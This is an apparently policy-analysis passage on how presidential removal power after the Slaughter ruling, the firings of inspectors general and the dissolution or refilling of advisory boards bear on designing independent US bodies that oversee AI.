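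An AI body would have trouble finding a historical precedent for its independence. Perhaps the closest in the opinions is the Mint Board of 1792, which oversaw the testing of the government's coins and had the chief justice as a member. The majority gave it no weight as a precedent because most of its members were cabinet secretaries whom the president could fire. Congress could try to copy the banks' structure instead, but the closest equivalent of private stockholders would be the AI companies, and letting them choose their own testers would be worse than presidential interference.

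*Cook* is still useful for any office that Congress can lawfully protect. The justices held that a fixed term combined with removal "for cause" gives an official an old common-law right to notice and a chance to reply before dismissal. The president must explain the evidence, offer some way to answer it and set a deadline. The cause must also be substantial, which depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and whether it bears on the official's duties. A court may keep the official in place during the case if the official is likely to win, which matters a great deal given what happened to Slaughter.

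### What the Court left open

Only five justices joined the part of *Slaughter* that leaves questions for later cases, because Justice Clarence Thomas declined to. That part expressly leaves open whether the president may fire judges on "non-Article III courts", such as the Tax Court, who lack the life tenure of ordinary federal judges. A tribunal that only heard companies' appeals against an AI regulator might claim the same treatment, but it could not count on getting it. The Merit Systems Protection Board also spends most of its time deciding cases, and the day after *Slaughter* the Supreme Court declined to hear Harris's appeal, which left in place the ruling that the president may fire the Board's members.

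An older precedent, *United States v. Perkins* (1886), supports protecting inferior officers from dismissal. The Navy had dismissed a cadet engineer to save money, and the Court held that when Congress lets a department head appoint an inferior officer, it may also restrict that officer's removal. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) describes the first ruling to apply *Perkins* after *Slaughter*. A district judge held that the precedent still protected Mary Comans, the chief financial officer of the federal disaster agency, who supervised about 450 employees and a budget of roughly $45 billion until the administration fired her in February 2025.

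One trial judge's decision is weak support. The administration argues that *Perkins* covers only minor officials with no policymaking or administrative authority, and at the *Slaughter* hearing its lawyer did not deny that the administration's reasoning also applied to inferior officers. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some of the majority's language was "exceptionally broad". But Baker and colleagues argue that the president loses no control when an inferior officer is protected, because a superior whom the president can fire can override that officer's decisions.

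Under this defense, the protection does little for an oversight body, because if a superior must be able to overrule the chief tester, the tester can keep the job and still lose control of the report.

Protection against dismissal may still be possible for bodies that do not carry out a mandate "against private parties". However, the majority never said that an agency without such a mandate lacks executive power. A diplomat gives no orders to American companies and is plainly an executive official. The Court's reference to powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely assist Congress, is more helpful. But its examples of bodies that Congress created without executive power include the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University, which bear little resemblance to a government laboratory with access to unreleased models.

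### Three AI bodies under the new rule

Suppose one act of Congress creates three AI bodies and gives their leaders six-year terms and protection from dismissal without cause. A new president dismisses all the leaders on the first day in office with the same one-line letter, and they sue.

The first body is an AI Commission that can block a model's release. If the president fired its members, they would almost certainly lose a legal challenge, because they issue binding orders to companies. Party balance or staggered terms would not change that. The commission itself would probably survive, since the justices usually strike down an invalid protection against dismissal and leave the rest of the statute in force. The president would then control the power to block any developer's model, including a political opponent's. Congress could make the blocking power lapse if the courts strike down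 the protection, but a president who wanted no regulation could then end that power by firing a commissioner and winning in court.

The director of the Model Evaluation Office would have a better case. The commerce secretary appoints the director, and the office tests models only with the developer's agreement and publishes the results. The director could argue that the office has no executive power or, failing that, that the director is an inferior officer protected by *Perkins*. Government lawyers would answer that the office belongs to an executive department and that its results feed into decisions such as export bans. They would cite *Collins* on agencies whose effects are indirect. The director might well win before a trial judge but would have poorer odds before the justices who decided *Slaughter*. Even if reinstated, the director would still work under a commerce secretary who could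 order the office not to publish its next report.

The Incident Board, whose members the president appoints with the Senate's consent, only investigates after something has gone wrong. Its members are probably principal officers, so *Perkins* would not help them. They would rely on the Court's words about investigative and informative powers, but the same opinion elsewhere calls investigative powers "quintessentially executive". Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, among the agencies likely to lose their independence.

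The outcome might depend on whether the Incident Board can issue subpoenas. A board that compels a company to hand over its logs is using government power against a private party. A board that relies on cooperation has a stronger legal position but may never see the logs. Congress could have the Justice Department issue subpoenas at the board's request, but the executive could then stop an investigation by refusing.

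### Control without dismissal

A president can also steer an independent agency without firing anyone. In February 2025, sixteen months before *Slaughter*, Trump signed Executive Order 14215. Since the 1980s, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, had reviewed major rules from ordinary departments before they took effect. The order extended that review to many independent agencies. It also directed the budget office to adjust how those agencies spend their appropriated funds to fit the president's priorities, and it made the legal interpretations of the president and the attorney general binding on the agencies' staff. It exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy.

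Under this order, the AI Commission would have to send the White House a draft rule on which models need approval, and the draft could wait there for months. The Model Evaluation Office would mostly be exempt from this review, because a test report is not a regulation. But the clause on legal interpretation could still apply to it. If the attorney general decided that a duty to publish results did not cover commercially sensitive ones, the office's lawyers would have to accept that reading.

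The order and the ruling reinforce each other. Before *Slaughter*, a commissioner who thought the order unlawful could have refused to comply and relied on the for-cause rule to prevent dismissal. Now the president can dismiss that commissioner immediately. The order may attract less attention than a firing because it leaves no vacancy or dismissal letter, yet it gives the president much the same control over rules.

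### What Congress can still do

The Congressional Research Service lists several partial substitutes for removal protection. Congress can take powers back from an agency or divide them among others, subject to the veto problem that Gorsuch described. It can require the Senate to confirm more officials. It can set a quorum, although a president who empties seats can then prevent the board from acting. It can also require more than a bare majority for a vote to pass.

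Senate confirmation makes it harder to install a loyalist but doesn't stop a president from dismissing the incumbent. It helps most when the Senate is willing to reject a nominee, which is less likely when the president's party controls it. An acting official can also run the office while the post is vacant. If Congress required Senate confirmation for the chief of an AI testing office, it might give up the best remaining argument for protecting that chief from dismissal. That argument relies on *Perkins*, which covers inferior officers whom a department head appoints. In *Myers*, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of a local postmaster whom the president had appointed with Senate confirmation.

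Supermajority voting is more promising, but its effect depends on what happens when a vote fails. On a five-member board with three members from the president's party, a four-vote rule requires at least one member from outside that party to agree. The Congressional Research Service warns that such a board may act slowly or not at all. If a developer needs the board's approval before releasing a model, deadlock blocks the release. But if the developer can release the model unless the board objects, a president who opposes regulation only has to keep the board from reaching four votes.

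A statute could use this to protect test reports, for example by making each one public after 60 days unless four of the five members vote to withhold it. The president's three allies could not suppress a report alone. Firing the other two members would not help either, as long as the law requires four votes even when seats are vacant. The president would have to find a compliant replacement from outside the party and win Senate confirmation for that person.

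The Supreme Court has accepted general procedural rules for agencies, but it has not ruled on one like this. Government lawyers would probably argue that the rule stops the president's chosen majority from running an executive agency. The statute would also need an exception for details that help attackers, and a hostile majority would try to use that exception to withhold as much of each report as it could.

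## Inspectors general: notice before dismissal and reports to Congress

Congress gave inspectors general, the auditors and investigators inside US agencies, a weaker safeguard than for-cause protection. A president may dismiss one for any reason but must tell Congress the reason 30 days beforehand. An AI oversight body could easily copy this rule, which is one of the few protections that might still hold up in court since *Slaughter*. Its main test came in January 2025, when Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one evening without first notifying Congress.

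### An auditor inside the agency

In the 1970s, congressional investigators found widespread waste in the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare and weaknesses in its audit units. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), Congress responded by creating an inspector general there, on the principle that auditors should work under one official with no programs to run or defend. The Inspector General Act of 1978 extended the arrangement to 12 departments and large agencies. By July 2026 there were 70 inspectors general. The president appoints half of them with the Senate's consent, and agency heads appoint the rest.

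By law, inspectors general must be chosen for their integrity and their skill in fields such as auditing and law, "without regard to political affiliation". They can read the agency's records, subpoena documents from outsiders and hire their own staff. The agency head has general supervision of the office but cannot block an audit or investigation, except in some cases involving national security. Inspectors general can recommend changes but cannot order the agency to make them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General* (2021) points out.

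In that respect an inspector general resembles an AI testing office that publishes its results but cannot ban a model. The main difference is that an inspector general examines the government, while an AI office would mostly examine companies.

Inspectors general report to Congress as well as to the agency head. An agency head who dislikes a finding may attach comments to the report but may not rewrite it or withhold it from Congress.

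### Thirty days and a reason

The 1978 Act let the president remove an inspector general at will, but required him to tell both houses of Congress why, with no deadline for doing so. Ronald Reagan dismissed 16 inspectors general when he took office in 1981, according to Wikipedia's *Office of Inspector General (United States)*, and later rehired some after members of Congress objected.

In 2008 Congress added a requirement of 30 days' written notice before dismissal, which gave its members time to object while the inspector general was still in the job. Barack Obama used the procedure a year later to remove Gerald Walpin, the inspector general of the national service agency. He told Congress that he no longer had the fullest confidence in Walpin, who spent the notice period on leave. Walpin sued for reinstatement and lost, according to Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia.

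In 2020 Trump removed or replaced at least four inspectors general, two of them acting, within two months. One was Michael Atkinson, who covered the intelligence agencies and had handled a whistleblower's complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine. In his letter to Congress, Trump gave lost confidence as the reason, much as Obama had in his. In public, Trump complained that Atkinson had taken "a fake report" to Congress. The House then passed a bill that would have allowed inspectors general to be dismissed only for faults listed in the bill, but it did not become law.

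Congress adopted a stricter notice rule in 2022. The president now has to give a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons", and disclose any inquiry into the inspector general's conduct. The law also limits when an inspector general can be put on leave, which had been an easy way to avoid the notice period. If a post falls vacant, the office's second-in-command normally takes over. The president can choose a different acting inspector general, but only someone who already works in an inspector general's office, and only after giving Congress 30 days' notice.

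Joe Biden followed these requirements in 2024 when he removed the inspector general of the Railroad Retirement Board after an inquiry into the working environment in that office. So the procedure can work when a president is willing to follow it.

### January 24, 2025

The White House personnel director emailed dismissals to inspectors general late on a Friday, the fifth day of Trump's second term. *Undoing Accountability* (Pasternak, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, reproduces the text. In two sentences, the director told each inspector general that their position was terminated "due to changing priorities", effective immediately, and thanked them for their service. Only the name of the department varied. The agencies then cut off their access to computers and buildings.

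The Washington Times (2025) listed the Commerce Department among those that lost their inspector general. The Commerce inspector general oversees NIST, which includes the US AI center, and could examine how the department handled the center's unpublished assessments. The inspector general could not investigate the White House officials who reportedly gave the order to stop publishing, because no statutory inspector general covers the White House.

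Trump called the firings "a very common thing to do" and said of those dismissed, "They're not my people". The White House described them as "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides*. Reagan's dismissals lend a little support to the claim that such firings are common, although they came 27 years before Congress required advance notice. A new president may also have honest doubts about auditors whom a rival appointed. But if the White House had evidence of partisanship, it should have put that evidence in the letter to Congress that the law requires. The dismissal emails contained no accusations. The reason given was "changing priorities", which is a strange reason to dismiss an auditor, whose job does not involve carrying out the president's priorities.

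### *Storch v. Hegseth*

Eight of the dismissed officials, led by Robert Storch of the Defense Department, sued on February 12. They asked the court to declare that they still held their posts, stop the government from obstructing them and award back pay. Judge Ana Reyes, a Biden appointee, ruled on September 24, eight months after the emails.

She wrote that it was "obvious" that Trump had broken the law. The statute required advance notice and detailed reasons, and he had given neither.

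The government mainly argued that the law was unconstitutional. Reyes called this "a close call under the best of circumstances", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. She thought that inspectors general were neither clearly inferior officers, whom Congress may sometimes protect, nor clearly principal ones. The Supreme Court had let Slaughter's dismissal stand two days before she ruled, and Reyes described the precedents limiting the president's removal power as on "thin—and rapidly melting—ice", according to Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law*. She did not decide the constitutional question and assumed for the sake of argument that the notice rule was valid.

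The plaintiffs lost on the remedy because they could not show irreparable harm, an injury that a later payment cannot make good, which they needed for an order putting them back in office. The Act had guaranteed them only a 30-day wait between the notice and the dismissal, so Reyes held that they had lost 30 days of work and that this loss was not irreparable. If she reinstated them, the president could send Congress a proper letter and lawfully remove them a month later. At a hearing in March, she had also worried that they might spend that month on leave, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

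This follows from the usual test for such orders, but it leaves out most of what the notice rule was for. The 30 days mainly benefit Congress. A committee can use them to hold a hearing, ask to see the evidence or warn that it will not confirm a replacement. Congress lost that opportunity and was not a plaintiff, although a group of senators filed a brief supporting the inspectors general. (Eric Soskin, the Transportation Department's inspector general until Trump dismissed him that same evening, filed one supporting the president.)

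Reyes may also have underestimated what a second attempt would have required. The White House would have had to write detailed, case-specific reasons for dismissing each of the eight people, whose records she praised at length. It might have done this quickly, and no court has yet said what happens if the reasons are flimsy or false. But Congress and reporters can at least check reasons given in a formal letter.

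She postponed the question of back pay until the Supreme Court had decided *Slaughter*. The case then resumed, and by late July 2026 both sides were preparing to ask for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, but the court had granted no relief. *Slaughter* strengthened the government's position, but it dealt with a limit on the reasons for dismissal, which the notice rule does not impose. A court could accept the duty to give reasons and still object to the waiting period, on the ground that a president should not have to keep an executive official for even a month.

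If the plaintiffs win, they will probably receive money. In a separate case, a federal judge in Manhattan held that the administration had unlawfully fired Maurene Comey, a prosecutor, and granted her back pay, according to Law360's *Maurene Comey Illegally Fired, Entitled To Pay, Judge Holds*. Prosecutors have a different legal status from inspectors general, so the decision only hints at how a court might rule for them. The inspectors general say they never lawfully lost their posts, which could entitle them to years of salary, but a court that valued the loss as Reyes did might award a month's pay, and either amount would be trivial to a hostile executive.

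### Dismissals, vacancies and replacements

Within weeks of the ruling, in October 2025, Trump fired Parisa Salehi, the inspector general of the Export-Import Bank, again without proper notice or a reason. Pasternak counted 21 dismissals between January 2025 and March 2026, while Government Executive's *Who watches the watchdogs?* (2026) put the number at "nearly 20" in June. The counts probably differ because Public Citizen includes two acting officials.

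Trump was slow to fill the posts. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, found that more than 75% of presidentially appointed inspector general posts were vacant in October 2025. By January 2026 Trump had eight new appointees in place, six of whom had held political or policy jobs in one of his administrations. Pasternak says that at least three had worked for the head of the agency they now oversee. Cheryl Mason, for example, was a senior adviser to the secretary of veterans affairs from January to July 2025 and became the department's inspector general in August. The Daily Signal's *Who's Watching the Watchdogs?* notes that she now also chairs the council that coordinates all the inspectors general.

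The Senate confirmed these people, and the requirement to ignore party affiliation, which Congress gave nobody a practical way to enforce, did not keep them out. Mason also had a long earlier career at the department, and knowing an agency well helps an auditor. But an inspector general may have to investigate decisions that the secretary made on the inspector's own advice, and outsiders then cannot easily tell whether a mild report means there was little to find.

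The limits on acting officials held up better, at least formally. By September 2025 Trump had replaced the acting heads of three offices, which the law allowed because he chose people who already worked for an inspector general. He could not give the job to one of the secretary's aides, but he could still choose someone he preferred from several thousand inspector general employees.

The offices also had about 12% fewer staff in early 2026 than in 2024, according to Public Citizen's analysis of government personnel data. The Treasury's main inspector general's office fell from 224 people to 156, and the Defense Department's from 1,874 to 1,616. Newhouse (2026), in *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*, cited a Partnership for Public Service finding that the average office in a Cabinet department had shrunk by 19% since the end of 2024. This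 higher figure is more recent and weights all offices equally, regardless of size. One unnamed office told House Democrats that its staffing was at its lowest known level and that it had lost mostly experienced auditors, according to a letter from Garcia (2025) and colleagues. The administration also withheld money from the inspectors general's council.

Some offices also published far fewer reports than usual in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year, according to an early analysis cited by the Congressional Research Service. In *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*, Katz and Alms (2026) described canceled reports and deleted web pages. The evidence that inspectors general are producing less is much stronger than the evidence that the new appointees have softened particular findings.

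*Despite firings, acting IG says it's "the best time"* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that an acting inspector general told an accounting conference in July 2026 that this was "the best time" to be in the profession, because of the government's focus on fraud. This may be sincere, since an administration can want its auditors to pursue fraud by contractors and benefit claimants without wanting to hear about its own conduct, much as the White House let the US AI center publish on Chinese models.

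The old system also had faults. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found that the panel investigating misconduct by inspectors general had missed certain deadlines in 76% of cases. Most inspectors general have no fixed term, so a poor one could stay for decades unless a president was willing to dismiss them.

### Reports that leave the building

Apart from notice, the main protection for inspectors general is a set of duties to send their findings outside the agency, by three main routes.

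| Document | Who sends it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Twice-yearly summary of the office's work | The agency head, who must leave it unaltered but may add comments | To Congress within 30 days of receiving it, to the public within 60 |
| "Seven-day letter" about an especially serious problem | The agency head, again unaltered | To Congress within seven days |
| Audits, inspections and recommendations | The inspector general, on the office's own website | Within three days of giving the agency head the final version |

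The first two routes go through the person whom the report may embarrass, and rely on that person to meet the deadline. The third is stronger because it needs nobody's cooperation. Since 2016 inspectors general have had to send the relevant committees of Congress, as well as the agency head, documents that recommend corrective action. This is the part of the model most worth copying for an AI testing office. A director who must post each finished report within three days, and send it to Congress and the secretary at the same time, can publish without having to start a conflict.

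How well this works depends on when the inspector general is dismissed. On February 10, 2025, Paul Martin, the inspector general for the foreign aid agency USAID, published a warning that staff cuts and the freeze on aid had undermined checks on where the money went, with $8.2 billion in humanitarian funds still unspent. Trump fired him the next day, but Congress and the public already had the warning.

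At the Education Department, René Rocque took over as acting inspector general after Trump dismissed her boss. On May 23, 2025, she told House committees in a letter that the department was denying and delaying her access to documents and staff. Trump replaced her on June 4, again after the letter had gone out.

Joe Allen ran the inspector general's office at the Federal Housing Finance Agency, whose director had accused several of Trump's opponents, as well as the Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook, of mortgage fraud. According to press reports that Pasternak cites, Allen was preparing to tell Congress that the agency was not cooperating with his office when Trump fired him in early November 2025. The publication rules did not help him because they apply only to finished reports and letters.

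Nobody outside the White House can prove why it dismissed any of the three, and Martin and Rocque might have gone anyway. But an inspector general who has watched this happen has good reason to delay a letter or write a vaguer one. This may reduce candor more than three dismissals suggest, but reports that nobody wrote are very hard to count.

Some inspectors general still report obstruction to Congress. In March 2026 Joseph Cuffari, the inspector general for the Department of Homeland Security, told Congress that the department had "systematically obstructed" his office and had denied or revoked its access to at least eight databases. A month earlier, the department's top lawyer had asked for a list of his open investigations and suggested that the secretary could shut investigations down. Cuffari could not order anyone to restore his access, but he could report the obstruction to Congress,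 the one institution able to cut the department's budget.

The offices themselves have lasted. USAID's Office of Inspector General has outlasted most of USAID. Congress funded it again for 2026, and it now oversees aid money that the State Department manages.

### The labor statistics commissioner

The Bureau of Labor Statistics is a useful comparison because it publishes politically sensitive numbers every month. On August 1, 2025, it reported weak hiring in July and cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. Hours later, Trump ordered that the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, be fired and said without evidence that the figures had been rigged to make him look bad. She was serving a four-year term, but the law did not limit the grounds for removing her.

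Large revisions are fair to criticize, and falling response rates to the bureau's surveys were a problem, but firing the commissioner was an odd way to address it. William Beach, who held the post in Trump's first term, explained that commissioners see the numbers only after staff have finished them.

The next report came out on schedule five weeks after the dismissal, under an acting commissioner, and was worse. It showed job growth of 22,000 in August and revised June's figure to a loss.

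The bureau's routine probably explains much of this. The bureau announces release dates far in advance, many career employees prepare each report by a published method, and investors wait for it at a fixed minute, so they would notice if someone suppressed a bad month's figures. A new commissioner could still gradually change the methods or drop a survey, and some people may stop trusting honest figures after seeing a commissioner fired over them.

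AI testing has no such routine yet. When the US AI center stopped publishing in June 2026, outsiders could not tell which reports were missing, because the center had never announced which models it would test or when the results were due. A statute could require a public list of tests under way, each with a release date. A hostile executive could still miss the dates, but outsiders could see which reports were late.

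### Notice without reinstatement

When no court will restore the official, a notice rule mostly makes dismissal harder for presidents who care about obeying it. Biden wrote to Congress, but Trump did not, and so far his only legal penalty has been a judge's statement that he broke the law. That statement has not protected any inspector general, though it is of some use to a later Congress that wants to tighten the rule.

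Congress had already tightened the rule twice, first by adding 30 days' notice to the required reasons and then by requiring the reasons to be detailed. A president who ignores that version would presumably ignore one that required 60 days' notice. Requiring more people to agree to a removal doesn't help much either. At agencies run by a board, two-thirds of the members must agree in writing before the board can remove the inspector general, but since *Slaughter* the president can dismiss the members of most such boards.

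It would be more useful if a dismissal had consequences that took effect without a judge. Suppose the director of an AI testing office is fired in a two-sentence email on a Monday evening. The statute could immediately put a career deputy, already named by the director, in charge. It could then require the deputy to send Congress, by Friday, a list of every test under way and a copy of every draft report. Details that would help attackers would go only to the intelligence committees. Under a rule like this, Joe Allen's unsent letter would have reached Congress.

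The president could fire the deputy on Tuesday. He could also order the staff to send nothing, and some would obey. But he would have to give one career employee after another an openly unlawful order while Congress was expecting a delivery on a known date. The rule would also make dismissal a poor way to keep a report quiet, since the firing would trigger delivery of the drafts to Congress.

Drafts contain mistakes, so such a rule could badly hurt a company over an early finding that the testers would have corrected a week later. Limiting the duty to drafts that the testers have already sent to the developer for comment would reduce this risk but would leave out the newest work.

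Congress could also set a fixed payment for dismissal without notice, such as two years' salary, so that the official would not have to prove what the lost month of notice was worth. The payment might reassure a good candidate who is deciding whether to leave a well-paid job at an AI company for a post from which they could be dismissed by email. It would not deter a president, because the president would not have to pay it.

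## Advisory and review boards: dissolved, emptied or refilled

Governments often give review work to boards of outside experts who meet a few times a year and keep their other jobs. This suits AI, because much of the expertise is in companies and universities, and a professor who wouldn't take a government post may agree to spend ten days a year on a board. An agency can often set up a board without a new law, and can usually dissolve it just as easily. In the first half of 2025, the Trump administration dissolved some boards, left one with too few members to act and replaced every member of another.

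### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 is mainly a law about openness, and it covers most groups of outsiders that advise the president or an agency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, each committee must follow rules on public notice and open meetings, and must have a charter stating its mission and duties, which the agency files with Congress. The charter lasts two years, and a committee cannot meet without a current one. An agency head can therefore end a committee that no law requires by letting its charter expire.

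The Act counts a committee as "non-discretionary" if Congress ordered its creation or a president created it. The term is confusing because a new president can cancel a predecessor's order on taking office, and with it a committee that exists only because of that order. Agencies have even more freedom over discretionary committees. In 1993 Bill Clinton told them to eliminate at least a third of these, and Trump gave a similar order in 2019. ACUS's *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a guide from the federal agency that studies government procedure, says that the number of committees not required by statute fell by 41% between 1993 and 2011, to 469.

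The Act also requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". This requirement is hard to enforce, which weakens it as a defense against a hostile executive. ACUS calls it an open question whether the Act itself lets anyone sue. Most challengers rely instead on the general statute on agency procedure, and some judges have held that "fairly balanced" is too vague for a court to apply. The Act also does not stop an agency head from dismissing the members.

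### Dissolved: the cyber and AI boards at Homeland Security

In May 2021, Joe Biden signed an executive order to create the Cyber Safety Review Board. The Department of Homeland Security set it up under a general power to form advisory committees, which also let the department exempt it from the 1972 Act. The board's officials and private experts studied serious hacking incidents and published what had gone wrong, much as crash investigators do, but they could not compel anyone to give evidence. Gizmodo's *Trump's DHS Guts Board Investigating Chinese Hacking Group Salt Typhoon* lists the board's earlier subjects, including the Log4Shell software flaw and the 2023 break-in at Microsoft Exchange.

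Within two days of Trump's return to office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed everyone on its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. According to Security Magazine's *Trump administration dismisses Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB)* (2025), the department wrote in a memo that it wanted to end the misuse of resources and focus on national security. The second reason is odd because the board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into major American telecommunications companies.

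A dismissed member told Axios that the inquiry was still at an early stage. Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) reports that notes from the interviews would remain, but Katie Moussouris, a former member, thought any successors would probably have to start from scratch. The dismissed member also said the board had needed a few years to learn how to run an investigation. The members of any re-created board might need just as long.

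The department told the dismissed members they were welcome to reapply. It could have let them finish the inquiry before replacing them, though a new government may reasonably want its own advisers, and a board's private members may work for competitors of the company they are investigating. *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), a blog post by a former adviser to the department, said the mass dismissal broke with past practice and would produce committees that told the department what it wanted to hear.

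The department dismissed the members of its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board at the same time. The board also lost its legal basis that week, because Trump had just revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had called for it. Its founding members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with academics and civil rights leaders. In November 2024 it had helped the department write a framework for using AI safely in power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure. The dismissals ended its advice on putting that framework into practice. Oversight suffered less than it did from the loss of the cyber board, because the AI board had never tested a model or investigated an accident, and several of its members ran the companies that most needed oversight.

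### Emptied: the privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews whether American counterterrorism programs respect people's rights. Congress created it in 2004, after the September 11 attacks, and made it an independent agency in 2007. The Senate confirms its five members to six-year terms, and no more than three may come from one party. The board needs three members for a quorum. It can read classified files and report on them, but it cannot order an intelligence agency to stop anything.

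In January 2025 the board had three Democrats and one Republican. The chair's term was about to end. Edward Felten's was too, but the law allows members to stay for up to a year after their terms expire. Travis LeBlanc's term ran until 2028, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). If Trump had done nothing, the board could have kept three members, the minimum for a quorum, for up to another year. He fired all three Democrats, although removing either Felten or LeBlanc would have broken the quorum once the chair left.

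LeBlanc and Felten sued, but the statute does not address dismissal. The 2004 version had stated that members served at the president's pleasure, and Congress removed those words in 2007. The two men could argue that the deletion showed Congress meant to protect them. According to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025), the Justice Department answered that the law contains no clear protection and that Congress was unlikely to have created one in the 2007 rewrite.

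Judge Reggie Walton, a George W. Bush appointee, ruled for the members in May 2025. He inferred that they were protected from being fired at will because the board was designed as a nonpartisan, expert body. If the president could fire members freely, Walton wrote, the board would be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. On July 1 a panel of the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended his order. The panel said Trump did not have to give a reason for the firings because the law does not require one, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

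That suspension has lasted unusually long for a temporary order. In October 2025 the appeals court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). In mid-November 2026, more than four months after *Slaughter*, James was still urging the judges to side with the board in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026). By then, LeBlanc and Felten had been out of office for more than 21 months.

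The privacy board gives no orders to companies, so its dismissed members could plausibly have claimed whatever protection *Slaughter* left to bodies without executive power. But their argument is weaker because the statute lists no grounds for dismissal. Judges can therefore rule for the president on its wording alone, without deciding whether such a limit would be constitutional. Congress would lose little by writing grounds for dismissal into the law for an AI review board, even if a court might later strike them down.

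The privacy board still exists and publishes. In October 2024, while it had a quorum, it adopted rules for working without one. Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* explains that the board's staff or its single remaining member could issue reports on a project the board had already opened, but these would not be reports of the board itself.

One such project concerned Section 702, a law that lets US agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a warrant. In 2023 the three Democrats recommended that agents get court approval before searching this material for information about Americans, and the Republican member Beth Williams disagreed. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), an April staff report that names Williams as the only board member, backed the surveillance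 powers. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, treated the report as Williams's work and said that no one should "fall for it".

The report may be right about Section 702, and Williams held her view long before Trump dismissed her colleagues. But a full board would have had to publish the argument for court approval alongside it.

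### Refilled: the vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends which vaccines Americans should receive and when. Its advice has unusual legal force because private insurers and Medicaid must cover the vaccines it recommends, and a federal program buys vaccines for children from its list, as the government's *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026) explains. A health secretary can ignore most advisory committees, but one who dislikes ACIP's advice has a much stronger reason to change its voting members.

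In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., an anti-vaccine activist, dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee and named the first replacements two days later. He said that the old committee had conflicts of interest and that, without the dismissals, Trump could not have appointed a majority until 2028. When terms are staggered, an outgoing government that fills many seats late can make its successor wait almost a whole presidency to appoint a majority. That would justify replacing some members early, but it does not explain dismissing all 17 at once.

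The new committee downgraded its recommendations on hepatitis B vaccines for newborns and on COVID-19 shots. In January 2026 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which ACIP advises, cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11 without consulting even the new members, according to AJMC (2026).

Medical groups sued, and in March Judge Brian Murphy used the "fairly balanced" rule to block 13 of Kennedy's appointees. He also suspended the committee's votes and the CDC's cuts. According to Your Local Epidemiologist's *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health*, Murphy found that only about six of the 15 members had meaningful expertise in vaccines. ACIP's charter requires its members to know about immunization, which gave Murphy a more definite standard than balance alone. An AI board's charter could likewise require experience in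 testing models or investigating software failures.

The government appealed the block on the appointees but not the parts of the ruling on the votes and the childhood schedule. At a hearing on October 6, some of the appeals judges doubted that Murphy had explained his authority for the block, according to Raymond (2026) in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*. Murphy had earlier asked both sides whether a 2025 Supreme Court decision about another health panel had taken ACIP outside the 1972 Act. The Act covers committees that advise, so if a committee's votes decide what insurers must pay for, the government can argue that the committee does more than advise, and the balance rule may no longer apply.

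Democrats have cleared out committees too. In March 2021 Biden's head of the Environmental Protection Agency, Michael Regan, dismissed more than 40 outside scientists from two advisory committees and invited them to reapply. Congress had created both committees by statute, but that did not protect their members. Regan said he was reversing political interference from Trump's first term, when the agency had barred scientists who held its research grants from serving. He had a point, since that rule excluded many of the academics who knew the subject best. But any new government can say that its predecessor's appointees were political. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members of both committees.

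### Quorum rules in both directions

A quorum rule can keep a captured board from acting. After Murphy's order, the government said that ACIP no longer had a quorum, and by early October it had canceled two meetings. Kennedy's critics could welcome this, because a judge had found the committee unqualified, but it also meant that the committee could not issue recommendations on flu shots.

At the privacy board, as at the National Labor Relations Board, the quorum rule helped the president instead. Changing how the law counts a quorum would leave a board vulnerable in a different way. If a seven-member AI review board has a fixed quorum of four, a president can stop its work by firing four members. If the law instead defines a quorum as a majority of the members in office, the president can fire six and leave one ally, who can then close every open inquiry alone.

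A better design would set different vote thresholds for different decisions. Staff could continue an open inquiry without a vote, but closing it or removing the staff director would take four votes, however many seats were empty. A president who emptied the board could then not get either approved.

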